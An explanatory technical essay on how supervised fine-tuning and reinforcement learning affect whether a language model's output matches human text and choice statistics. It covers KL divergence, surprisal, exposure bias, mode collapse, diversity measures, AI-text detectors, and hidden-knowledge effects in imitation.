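# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared: which makes a language model's output statistically like human text and behaviour

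## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and what it means to match human statistics

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is and writes by drawing from those probabilities. To build an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, developers usually first train a model to continue text from a very large collection, most of it written by people, and then tune it to answer questions and follow instructions. They do most of this tuning with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

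Both methods change how closely the model's output resembles what people write and do. This matters to researchers who use language models in place of human participants, for example to predict how a population would respond to a policy, and to readers who find assistants' prose monotonous. SFT on human text trains a model to match the human distribution, while RL trains it to maximise a reward, whether or not that makes its output more human-like. In practice, however, models trained only to imitate people still don't match human statistics, and some forms of RL bring models closer to them.

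### From base model to assistant

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts them one at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's textbook on post-training, writes this as

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

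The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it in its context. A token with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprisal, and one with probability 1/1024 has ten. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from it. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and it is zero if one token is certain and highest if all tokens are equally likely.

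Whoever runs the model can change that spread with a setting called temperature (T). The sampling program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on the large text collection but not yet tuned. The RLHF Book illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's base model, named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, dated news items and facts about the calendar, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant with a fully public training recipe, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.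 The base model's answer is less helpful, but it may well be more representative of the text that follows such words on the internet.

Post-training is everything that turns the first kind of model into the second. It usually starts with SFT, followed by preference tuning through either RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO). In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of human preference judgements. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Many recipes then add RLVR, where the reward is an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

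SFT examples need not come from people. According to the RLHF Book, OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them human-written. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million, most of them generated by other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. SFT therefore often trains an assistant to imitate other assistants, and the results are weak evidence of what imitating people would do.

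### The two objectives

SFT runs the model over an example text and, at every position, adjusts the model's weights so that the actual next token becomes more probable. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the model always predicts from the example's own beginning and never from text it has produced itself. Let P be the distribution from which the examples come, Q the model's distribution, x a prompt and y an answer. SFT minimises the average surprisal of the examples:

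SFT loss = average of −log Q(y | x), over examples (x, y) drawn from P

This has a close connection to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = average of [log P(y | x) − log Q(y | x)], over examples (x, y) drawn from P

The first term inside the brackets does not depend on the model. Its average is the negative of the entropy of the examples, H(P). As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, shows, it follows that

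SFT loss = KL(P‖Q) + H(P)

Lowering the loss is the same as lowering the divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only if Q equals P. If people wrote the examples, a model at that minimum would produce every possible answer exactly as often as those people do, including the clumsy and mistaken ones. Training aims for this minimum, although real runs do not reach it.

RL starts from a reference model, Q₀, which is often the model that SFT has just produced. It maximises

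RL objective = average of r(x, y), over answers y drawn from Q, − β · KL(Q‖Q₀)

Here r is the reward and β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. For instance, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used β = 0.05 and took the SFT model as the reference. Some developers leave out this penalty, known as the KL term. Lambert lists the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models of 2026, among those without it.

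This formula has no term for similarity to human writing. With the penalty, the optimum is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted towards high reward, so how human-like the output is depends on what the reward favours and how human-like the reference was. Without the penalty, the model can reach the maximum by always giving the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that this collapse is a separate problem from a faulty reward. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text were the best, nobody would want a model that could write only that text. Human writing is spread over many texts that are merely acceptable, and maximising an average score does nothing to preserve that spread.

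The two formulas also contain the KL divergence in opposite directions. The forward direction, KL(P‖Q), averages over texts from the target distribution. The reverse direction, which the RL penalty KL(Q‖Q₀) uses, averages over the model's own texts. Suppose people answer a question with A half of the time and with B the other half, while a model gives A 99% of the time. In natural-logarithm units, the forward divergence from the human distribution to the model is about 1.61 and the reverse is about 0.64. If the model's share of B shrinks towards zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, because half of all human answers become impossible under the model. The reverse divergence levels off at only 0.69, even though the model has dropped half of what people say. This is why Lambert calls forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

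### Three things a model could match

"Statistically like human text" can refer to several properties, and a model may have one of them without the others.

One of these statistics is the surprisal profile, which describes how predictable a text is on average, how much that varies from token to token, and in what rhythm. Psycholinguists studied surprisal long before it was used to detect AI text, because readers need more time and effort for high-surprisal words. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) used GPT-2, a small older model, to compute the surprisal of every token in 200 human essays and 200 GPT-4 Turbo essays on comparable topics. The GPT-4 Turbo essays clustered at lower average surprisal and varied less from token to token. Basani and Chen attribute the gap to the fact that language models maximise likelihood. That explanation seems insufficient,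 because pretraining maximises the likelihood of human text, and a model that had learned the human distribution perfectly would reproduce human surprisal, including its variation, at temperature 1. GPT-4 Turbo is also a post-trained assistant, so the experiment cannot show at which stage of training the variation was lost.

Surprisal values also depend on the model that computes them, and a larger model usually assigns lower surprisal to the same text. *Detecting Subtle Differences between Human and Model Languages* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore standardised the values within each text and used a Fourier transform to compare how they rise and fall through the text. Human and model texts differed most in the slow fluctuations. Machine text had more power at these low frequencies for most combinations of genre and model, but GPT-4's stories and news texts had less power there than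 human text.

Another property of human answers is their variety. If a hundred people each write a short story, the stories will differ in plot, tone and vocabulary. The corresponding property of a model is output diversity, or how much repeated samples differ. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity within a prompt by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 inputs, and diversity across prompts by taking one answer per input. A model could score low on the second measure alone if it treated every topic the same way.

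The remaining property is the frequency of human choices. If 70% of people pick option A and 30% pick B, a faithful model should give A a probability of 0.7. A model can be as varied as people are without matching these frequencies. If it picks A 30% of the time and B 70%, it has the same entropy as the human population but is wrong about what most people do. Human choices also include errors. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. In their sample transcript, a participant has to press one key for real English words and another for invented ones, and classifies "seaplane" as invented. A good model of the participants should make that mistake about as often as they do, even though a good assistant should almost never make it.

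### Scoring human text versus comparing samples

Researchers can test any of these properties either by measuring how much probability the model assigns to human-written text or by comparing text the model generates with human text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the second method. It has a base model and its post-trained version continue the same human-written beginnings, then compares both continuations with the one a person wrote.

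The results can differ enormously. Suppose a model writes perfectly human text half of the time and gibberish the other half. It gives every human text at least half the probability that a perfect model would, so the text's total surprisal is at most one bit higher. Over 500 tokens, that is at most 0.002 bits per token, too little to notice in a test score, yet about half of the model's samples are unreadable. If a model has instead memorised one good human essay and always outputs it, every sample passes as human, but the model assigns zero probability to every other essay.

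Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MAUVE* that the first failure occurs because scores such as perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, never involve any text from the model. SFT has the same gap because its loss is such a score. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* describes this as training for next-token prediction under teacher forcing, whereas users receive a rollout, a text that the model generates by itself token by token. An early mistake in a rollout can leave the model continuing from an opening that no human wrote.

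### The measures

The simplest way to compare samples of model and human text is an n-gram distance, which measures how much the frequencies of n-grams (runs of n tokens) differ between them. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, the independent developer Rosmine (2026) uses the Euclidean distance between the two lists of frequencies, because KL divergence on such lists mostly reflects tokens that appear in only one sample. But the Euclidean distance can depend mostly on very common tokens. For one SFT model, ten of them, including "the" and the full stop, accounted for 87% of the squared distance.

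Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares content. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content lie close together, and a kernel function k converts closeness into a similarity score. With x and x′ from human text and y and y′ from the model,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

If human and model texts have the same distribution, a human text and a model text are, on average, as similar as two texts from the same set, and the result is zero.

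MAUVE, introduced by Pillutla and colleagues, also starts from embeddings. It sorts human and model texts into shared clusters and compares the two histograms. Reverse KL would capture text that the model writes and people would not, and forward KL would capture human text that the model fails to cover. Either can be infinite, so MAUVE compares each histogram with mixtures of the two, plots the two resulting divergences against each other and reports the area under the curve. A score of 1 means the histograms are identical, but scores close to 1 can be uninformative. Rosmine tuned models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on web text, and their best MAUVE scores were 0.997, 0.996 and 0.997, while the best MMD values improved from 0.047 to 0.037. The MAUVE scores no longer distinguished the models, but the MMD values showed that the match was still incomplete.

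Other measures describe only how much a set of texts varies. Their scores must be compared with a score for human text, because a model can exceed human diversity by writing nonsense. The count of distinct n-grams measures variety of wording. Kirk and colleagues also use a classifier that checks sampled sentences for contradiction and entailment, and treat a set with more contradictions as more diverse. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average similarity between pairs of texts. To compute the Vendi score, one takes the eigenvalues of the matrix of all pairwise similarities, scales them to sum to one, and takes the exponential of their entropy. *The Vendi Score* (2022) interprets the result as the effective number of dissimilar items in a sample, so sixteen copies of one story score 1 and sixteen wholly unrelated stories score 16.

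Two sets of texts can have the same mean embedding distance but different Vendi scores. A set of sixteen stories made up of eight copies of one story and eight copies of an unrelated one has a mean distance between pairs of 0.53 and a Vendi score of 2. Sixteen different stories in which every pair has a similarity of 0.47 have the same mean distance but a Vendi score of 7.7. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures on data with known diversity, varying the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them and how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure in the field, did worse than several alternatives on all three, so results based on it alone deserve some caution.

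AI-text detectors predict whether a machine wrote a text. Some compute statistics of token probabilities under an existing language model, and others are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their results are hard to interpret. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that two detectors identified fully machine-written benchmark text at nearly the same rate, 72% and 73%. On text that people had written together with a language model, the open version of the detector Pangram flagged 94% and the detector Binoculars 34%. Post-training also strongly affects the results. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026), two commercial detectors rated continuations by base models as far more human than those by instruction-tuned versions. A text may therefore be rated human only because it lacks the habits of an assistant.

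The standard measure for human choices is the negative log-likelihood of human responses, also called surprisal. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) computes it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token of a participant's actual response, then adding up the results. Lower scores are better. The measure penalizes overconfidence heavily. If 70% of people choose A over B, a model that assigns A a probability of 0.7 averages 0.61 per response, using natural logarithms. A model that assigns A a probability of 0.99 averages 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip, even though it always predicts the majority choice correctly.

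### Stories that all end in a wedding

Researchers at OpenAI once trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its text drifted towards a wedding party, usually through a plausible transition. At least once, the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. This is an extreme case of mode collapse, a large loss of output diversity in which most samples fall on one or a few answers.

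A model like that could still have normal entropy at each token. Suppose a story has 500 tokens with an average entropy of 3 bits, or 1,500 bits in total, and that human stories divide evenly among sixteen kinds of ending. The choice of ending then accounts for only 4 of the 1,500 bits. A model that always ends its stories with the wedding, but otherwise varies its wording as much as people do, has an entropy of 2.992 bits per token instead of 3. It has lost fifteen of the sixteen endings, but no plot of token entropy would show the difference.

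The other measures would differ in how well they detect this. The surprisal profile would look normal and distinct n-grams would barely change, since the sentences do differ. An n-gram distance would register that words like "bride" and "champagne" are more frequent, but this would have little effect compared with a small shift in the frequency of "the". Mean embedding distance and the Vendi score should fall if the embeddings represent plot and the researcher embeds the endings. If the researcher embeds whole stories, varied openings could hide much of the loss of diversity. MMD and MAUVE depend on the embeddings in the same way.

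Measuring the model's average surprisal per token on human stories would not help much either. If the model assigned a 500-token story that ends in a funeral 20 bits more surprisal than a good model of human writing would, the difference would be only 0.04 bits per token. The quickest way to expose the collapse is to ask the model how the story ends, offer the sixteen kinds of ending as options, and compare its probabilities with the frequencies among human writers. The 20 bits would then fall on a single answer instead of being averaged over 500 tokens.

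## Why supervised fine-tuning on human text can miss the human distribution

Models fine-tuned on human text still don't match its statistics, even though the SFT loss is lowest when a model produces every text exactly as often as people do. Some models become less predictable than people as a text goes on, while others give almost the same answer every time. One cause is that small errors at each token add up over a long text. A model may also be too limited to represent everything people write, its training data usually contain only one answer to each prompt, and the people who wrote those answers had information that the model lacks.

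### How small errors add up

The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts therefore splits into one term for each position t:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over t of the average of KL(P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)), over beginnings y₁ … yₜ₋₁ drawn from P

This identity is the chain rule for KL divergence. Each term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from people's after a human-written beginning, which is the gap that SFT trains the model to reduce. Suppose the average term is 0.01 nats (a nat is the unit of surprisal in natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). That is small next to a total loss of two or three nats per token, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, so a typical human text is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less probable under the model than among people.

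How much this harms the model's own writing depends on which tokens received the missing probability. If they were slightly unusual but acceptable words, a reader might never notice. But if at every step the model gave 0.1% of its probability to tokens that nobody would write there, and divided the rest as people do, 63% of 1,000-token texts would contain at least one such token (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The divergence would be only 0.001 nats per token, a tenth of the gap above. If all of the 0.01 nats came from implausible tokens, practically every text of that length would contain one.

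Pinsker's inequality limits the damage. The probability that a text has some property, such as containing an implausible token, can differ between two distributions by at most √(KL/2), where KL is their divergence over the whole text. In the 63% case, the total divergence is 1 nat and the limit is 0.71, so the example is close to the worst possible. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than 0.05 would require a total of 0.005 nats, or five millionths of a nat per token. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the inequality to show that even an extremely accurate next-token predictor comes with almost no guarantee about its long texts. A developer also couldn't easily check for such accuracy, because the loss includes the entropy of human text, which nobody knows to a millionth of a nat.

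### Drift on the model's own text

The arithmetic so far leaves out how an implausible token affects later ones. The token becomes part of the text that the model continues, and teacher forcing never trains the model on such text. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use "exposure bias". After an odd word, the model's next-token probabilities may be wrong by far more than 0.01 nats. These errors barely affect the loss, because it weights each beginning by how often people write it, and people almost never write this one.

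The harm from a mistake depends on whether the model recovers. Suppose again that it picks an implausible token with probability 0.001 at each step. If it never recovers, an average of 37% of the tokens in a 1,000-token text lie at or after the first mistake. If it returns to normal after about ten tokens, about 1% of the tokens are affected. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an error. That assumption seems too strong for prose, because a writer can correct a wrong word in the next clause, and a base model's training data contain plenty of such corrections.

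Measuring the drift directly requires the target's next-token probabilities after text that the model has written. When the target is another model, researchers can compute them. *DistillLens* (2026), a paper on training a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher", uses a metric it credits to Arora and colleagues. The metric adds up the divergence between teacher and student along the student's own text, subtracts the error that the student would accumulate without exposure bias, and reports the excess as a percentage. Researchers don't have next-token probabilities for how people would continue arbitrary machine text, so studies of human language need a more indirect test.

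Braverman and colleagues found a mismatch in entropy. If a model matched the human distribution perfectly, its own text would be as predictable to it, on average, as human text at every position. They compared the two for four models using perplexity, which can be read as the effective number of choices for the next word. Every model had a higher perplexity on its own text than on human text. The gap was smallest for a transformer with a perplexity of 28.1 on human text and 34.7 on its own. For GPT-2, then new, the figures were 23.7 and 61.2, a difference of about 1.4 bits per token. The entropy of the generated text started near the human level and rose as the text went on.

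Drift raises surprisal, but in the detection experiment described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo's essays had lower surprisal than human essays. Exposure bias therefore cannot explain why assistants' prose is so predictable. If anything, post-training and cautious sampling settings have more than cancelled its effect.

The drift also appears in models much larger than GPT-2. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested 19 base models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story from a Reddit writing forum or a solution to a programming problem, and let it continue, limiting samples to 1,024 tokens. Surprisal on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly with position, while the entropy of the models' own continuations rose.

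For prose, larger models drifted about as badly as small ones. In the two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap between entropy and log loss on the articles and stories shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13, so a model ten times larger would have a gap only about a quarter smaller. In the older families it hardly shrank. The gap shrank faster for code, with an exponent of about −0.35 in the newer families, so a tenfold increase in size more than halves it.

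Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of derailing. A program memorises m tokens from a distribution in which the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. It then generates text by drawing from those tokens, and switches to high-entropy nonsense once it draws one that appeared only once in training. The chance of drawing such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1). For prose, α is about 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps, because a larger collection always brings in new words that occur once. For the code dataset, α is 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to what they measured. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only three datasets, and a program that counts single tokens is much simpler than a transformer. The same reasoning would also have to hold for rare ideas and situations.

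These were base models, but SFT uses the same loss and teacher forcing. For SFT, *Matching Features, Not Tokens* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, tuned on programming answers, drifted further from the reference answers as its answers grew longer. Drift was measured as the distance between the average embedding of the model's answers and the embedding of the reference. This distance would grow somewhat even with a perfect model, because longer texts vary more. But some of the drift was avoidable, since a model trained directly on this measure, with a method covered under "Training methods that reward matching the human distribution", had a smaller distance at every length.

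The usual remedy is to lower the temperature or cut off improbable tokens, but this reduces variety. Braverman and colleagues proved that raising the probability of every whole text to a suitable power, and then rescaling, corrects the entropy without making human text less probable. This is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues proved that a model could achieve nearly the same result by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how much entropy would follow it, provided that another model can predict this future entropy accurately. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, so nobody is likely to run it as it stands. Still, the proof shows that generating text one token at a time does not by itself force a choice between stability and variety.

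### Whether errors must grow with length

Theorists have long argued that copying an expert step by step goes wrong quickly. In imitation learning this method is called behaviour cloning, and SFT is an instance of it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) summarises the classical argument. Over H steps, a learner has H chances to make its first mistake, and one mistake can spoil all the steps that remain, so the total error can grow with H². For example, when a self-driving car drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera views no longer match any that its human teacher recorded, and it drifts further.

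Foster and colleagues showed that this picture is too gloomy for the loss that language models use. Minimising the summed token surprisals amounts to fitting the distribution of whole texts by maximum likelihood, so standard guarantees for maximum likelihood apply. Let D² be the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible texts, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions without overlap. If a developer chooses among M candidate models, one of which is exactly right, then after training on n texts, with probability at least 1 − δ,

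D² ≤ 2 · log(M/δ) / n

The bound does not depend on the length of the texts. With a million candidates, 10,000 training texts and δ = 0.01, it is 0.0037.

This does not contradict the chain rule. For the error over the whole text to stay fixed as the text gets longer, the error per token must shrink in proportion. Under the theorem's conditions it does, because longer texts also supply more tokens to learn from. If a real model's gap remains at 0.01 nats per token, its total error grows with the length of the text. The conditions are also demanding: the model must use the same parameters at every position, training must find a good optimum, and one of the candidates must equal the target.

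Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate expert networks. When the expert controlled a simulated walking figure or played an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not make the imitation noticeably worse. In their language task, a small transformer learned to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order by imitating another of the same architecture, and its disadvantage relative to the expert grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer bracket sequences require a more complicated function, and the expert's weights grew accordingly. Ordinary writing is probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because the later chapters of a novel must stay consistent with everything before them.

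### When the model cannot represent what people write

The guarantee fails if no setting of the model's weights reproduces the human distribution. A one-dimensional example shows what the forward KL divergence does in that case. Let the target be an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and let the model be a single bell curve with mean m and variance v. Its average surprisal on the target is

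½ · log(2πv) + average of (x − m)² / (2v)

The best m is the mean of the target, which is 0. The best v is the average of x², which is each peak's variance plus its squared distance from the centre, 1 + 9 = 10. This is the best single bell curve by SFT's standard, but it imitates the target poorly. At the midpoint, where the target is almost empty, the model's density is about 28 times too high. A quarter of the model's samples fall between −1 and 1, compared with 2.3% of the target's.

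The fit is so wide because forward KL is mass-covering, which means it penalizes a model more for missing a peak than for putting probability between the peaks. In writing, the two peaks might be formal and casual emails, and the middle might be an email that opens with "Dear Professor" and continues in slang.

Language models are far more flexible than a single bell curve. A mixture of two bell curves would fit the target exactly under the same loss. A next-token model can similarly give "Dear" and "hey" half of the probability each, then continue in whichever style the first word set. It blends the two styles only if it later loses track of that choice. The bell-curve example therefore shows what happens when a model is limited, but not how limited actual language models are.

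Text length matters when no available model matches the target exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the best available model comes close, with a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² over whole texts. They constructed examples in which next-token training instead selects a model whose distance on this measure grows in proportion to ε²H, where H is the text length in tokens, until it nears its maximum. With ε² = 0.001 and texts of 1,000 tokens, training could still select a bad model even though a nearly perfect one was available. This can happen when the better model is right about almost all texts but makes a few real ones nearly impossible, because a model that is slightly wrong everywhere can then have a lower log loss.

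Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no other loss that sums over tokens avoids this growth in the worst case. A different estimator avoids it, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently for large models. It is unclear how often natural language resembles these worst cases.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the most optimistic result. It considers tests that read the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, and try to tell whether a person or the model wrote those k tokens. It proves that, for a standard type of recurrent network, minimising the next-token loss is enough to make every such test up to a given size fail. If a test could tell the two apart, one could use it to make the continuations it attributes to the model less probable, which would lower the loss by a known amount. A slightly larger network could include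 that correction, so once a network of that size no longer lowers the loss by that amount, no such test exists. The required network size grows only polynomially with k and does not depend on the length of the document.

The theorem does not fully rule out drift. It covers only the k tokens after a human-written opening, so a 1,000-token rollout needs a network built for k = 1,000. The proof's bound on running time grows faster than exponentially with k. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum, which gradient descent may not do.

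Cao and Vempala illustrate another kind of limit with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A person can easily write such a line by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but the text puts the product before the primes, so a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number. The prompt fully determines the answer, but as far as anyone knows, no feasible network can find it for large enough numbers.

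If too little capacity were the main reason for drift, larger models should drift much less. For prose, the measurements by Cao, Valiant and Liang show only a small improvement. But larger models also train on larger collections, which contain more rare material to get wrong, and the training data of three of the four families are not public. No experiment has yet varied model size and data independently to separate the two explanations.

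### One answer per prompt

A lack of capacity makes a model too broad. Too much capacity on too little data makes it too narrow.

Suppose 70% of people answer a question with A and 30% with B. In SFT, each A in the training data raises the model's score for A in proportion to 1 − Q(A), where Q(A) is the model's probability of answering A, and each B lowers it in proportion to Q(A). If Q(A) is already 0.7, the score rises by 0.3 units in 70% of cases and falls by 0.7 units in 30%, so the changes cancel and the model keeps the human split. But this balance requires many people's answers. If the data contain only one answer, A, and training repeats it, no B answers lower the score, and the probability of A rises towards 1.

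SFT datasets usually look like this, with thousands of prompts and one answer for each. On such data, a model can reach the lowest possible training loss, zero, by memorising each recorded answer. A model that matched the true frequencies would look worse, with a loss of 0.61 nats on the A-or-B question, where people split 70/30. But it does better on other people's answers. Two people drawn at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a model that gives 99% probability to the first person's answer averages a loss of 1.94 nats on the second person's, while the model with the true frequencies still averages 0.61.

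Whether the model memorises individual answers depends on how much it generalises across prompts. If a thousand similar questions have 700 answers of A and 300 of B, a model that treats them as one kind of question learns the 70/30 split, even though no prompt occurs twice. Memorising starts when training repeats the same examples many times and the model can tell them apart. A test on unseen human answers would detect this, because their surprisal starts to rise while the training loss is still falling.

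In the post *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) considers a related complaint about SFT, that the loss penalizes every deviation from the example's wording even though there are many good ways to say the same thing. Goldberg found this intuitive but unconvincing, because SFT works well in practice. That may be a sufficient reply if the goal is usefulness. A model that always chooses one good phrasing is a fine assistant, but it doesn't reproduce the variety of phrasings found across a population.

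Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two ways in which SFT narrows a model. The model can neglect patterns that are rare in the tuning data, and it can forget the variety it learned in pretraining. The forgetting can happen even without memorisation, because a small, tidy dataset covers little of what people write. They tuned models from several families, mostly on the Alpaca instruction dataset, and found that the output became less varied. But Alpaca's answers came from an OpenAI model, so part of the narrowing may be accurate imitation of a narrow source.

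Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, argue that the loss itself reduces variety by driving the model towards the one solution in the data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematical problems and measured the overlap in wording between its sampled solutions with Self-BLEU, where a higher score means more overlap. Standard SFT scored 43.12, and adding a penalty for overconfidence only at positions where several tokens were plausible lowered the score to 35.57. The choice of loss therefore affects variety, but how far either model was from people remains unknown, because the comparison included no human solutions and the starting model had already gone through post-training.

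Cao, Valiant and Liang compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning lowered the entropy of the generated text and made human text less probable. Among the largest models, entropy was too high before tuning and too low after it. The tuned models had gone through more than supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall came from training on a single answer per prompt.

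### What the writer knew and the model does not

The remaining problem is that people write using information that never appears in the text, such as what they saw, whom they are addressing and what they intend. Even a perfect model trained on unlimited text would learn what such people write without having that information.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give a minimal example in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model is trained on records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. In these records, the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize. From these records, the model learns to pick a box at random and then predict with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half. The model treats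 its own guess as an informed choice, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

The mistake lies in how the model updates. Let θ be what the expert knew, a an action and o what the action revealed. If an expert acted, the action is itself evidence about θ:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

If the model acted without knowing θ, its action carries no such evidence, and the middle factor has to go:

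P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a), from the theory of causal inference, marks an action that someone set from outside and that θ did not influence.

Their second example shows how the error can persist. A gambling machine has five arms. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. A slightly careless expert, who knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitating this expert starts by giving each arm a 0.2 probability of being the best. Suppose it pulls arm 3, which is not the best, and wins nothing. By the second formula, the probability it gives arm 3 should fall to 0.08. If it counts its own pull as an expert's, the probability rises to 0.33, because the supposed expert choice outweighs the loss. The model is then more likely to pull arm 3 again, and it treats each further pull as more evidence that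 arm 3 is best. Ortega and colleagues simulated 20 rounds three times with each formula. With the first, the model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. With the second, it found the best arm in all three. Three runs only illustrate the effect, but the calculation explains why it occurs.

In conversation, a model that has guessed what is on a restaurant's menu may then treat that guess as evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected the order to tacos. A more expressive model or more examples can reduce drift from exposure bias, but not this fault, which shrinks when the conversation includes what the writer would have known. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and having an expert show what they would have done at that point. A fixed collection of human texts can't provide this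 because it contains no expert reactions to the model's mistakes.

However, when a model writes a whole text alone, it is correct to treat its own words as an ordinary writer's words. The records of the boxes all end with a prize, so a model that writes "I opened the left box and found the prize" matches them perfectly. Treating its own words as evidence about the author also keeps the text coherent. After "as a nurse", the rest should sound like a nurse, but a model that ignored this evidence would switch authors at every token. By the chain rule, a perfect next-token model reproduces the distribution of complete human texts, including the effects of knowledge their writers left unstated. The delusion appears when something outside the model supplies the next part, such as a user, a search result or the real content of the box. It is therefore much more likely to cause problems in conversations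 and simulated decisions than in the surprisal profile of an essay.

### Confident answers without the knowledge

Factual questions are the most familiar case of hidden knowledge. Goldberg's post credits this argument to a 2023 talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Suppose a training set contains 100 correctly answered questions about people's birth years, and the base model can reliably recall 60 of the answers. On these 60, SFT teaches the model to answer from what it has stored. On the other 40, it raises the probability of a particular year that the model has no basis for choosing. If the model only memorises those 40 years, the training does little harm or good. If it generalises, it learns to answer any birth-year question with a definite year, whether or not it can recall one. It will then name a year for an unfamiliar person with 50 plausible birth years, and be right about 2% of the time.

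The model's answers resemble human writing in form, but their frequencies differ from those of two groups of people. The people who wrote the training answers knew the years or looked them up, so they were right more often than the model, which lacks that knowledge. Most people asked about the same stranger without a reference book would say that they didn't know, which the model does less often because it copies the writers' phrasing.

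A trainer cannot simply add "I don't know" to the data, because that requires knowing which 40 facts the model lacks. Schulman and Goldberg conclude that truthful answering needs RL, which can penalise wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1, guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Goldberg adds that RL cannot reward an admission that the model never produces, so the model first needs some SFT on such answers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman also saw problems with RLHF as OpenAI practised it. The reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better, and human raters sometimes lacked the information to check a claim.

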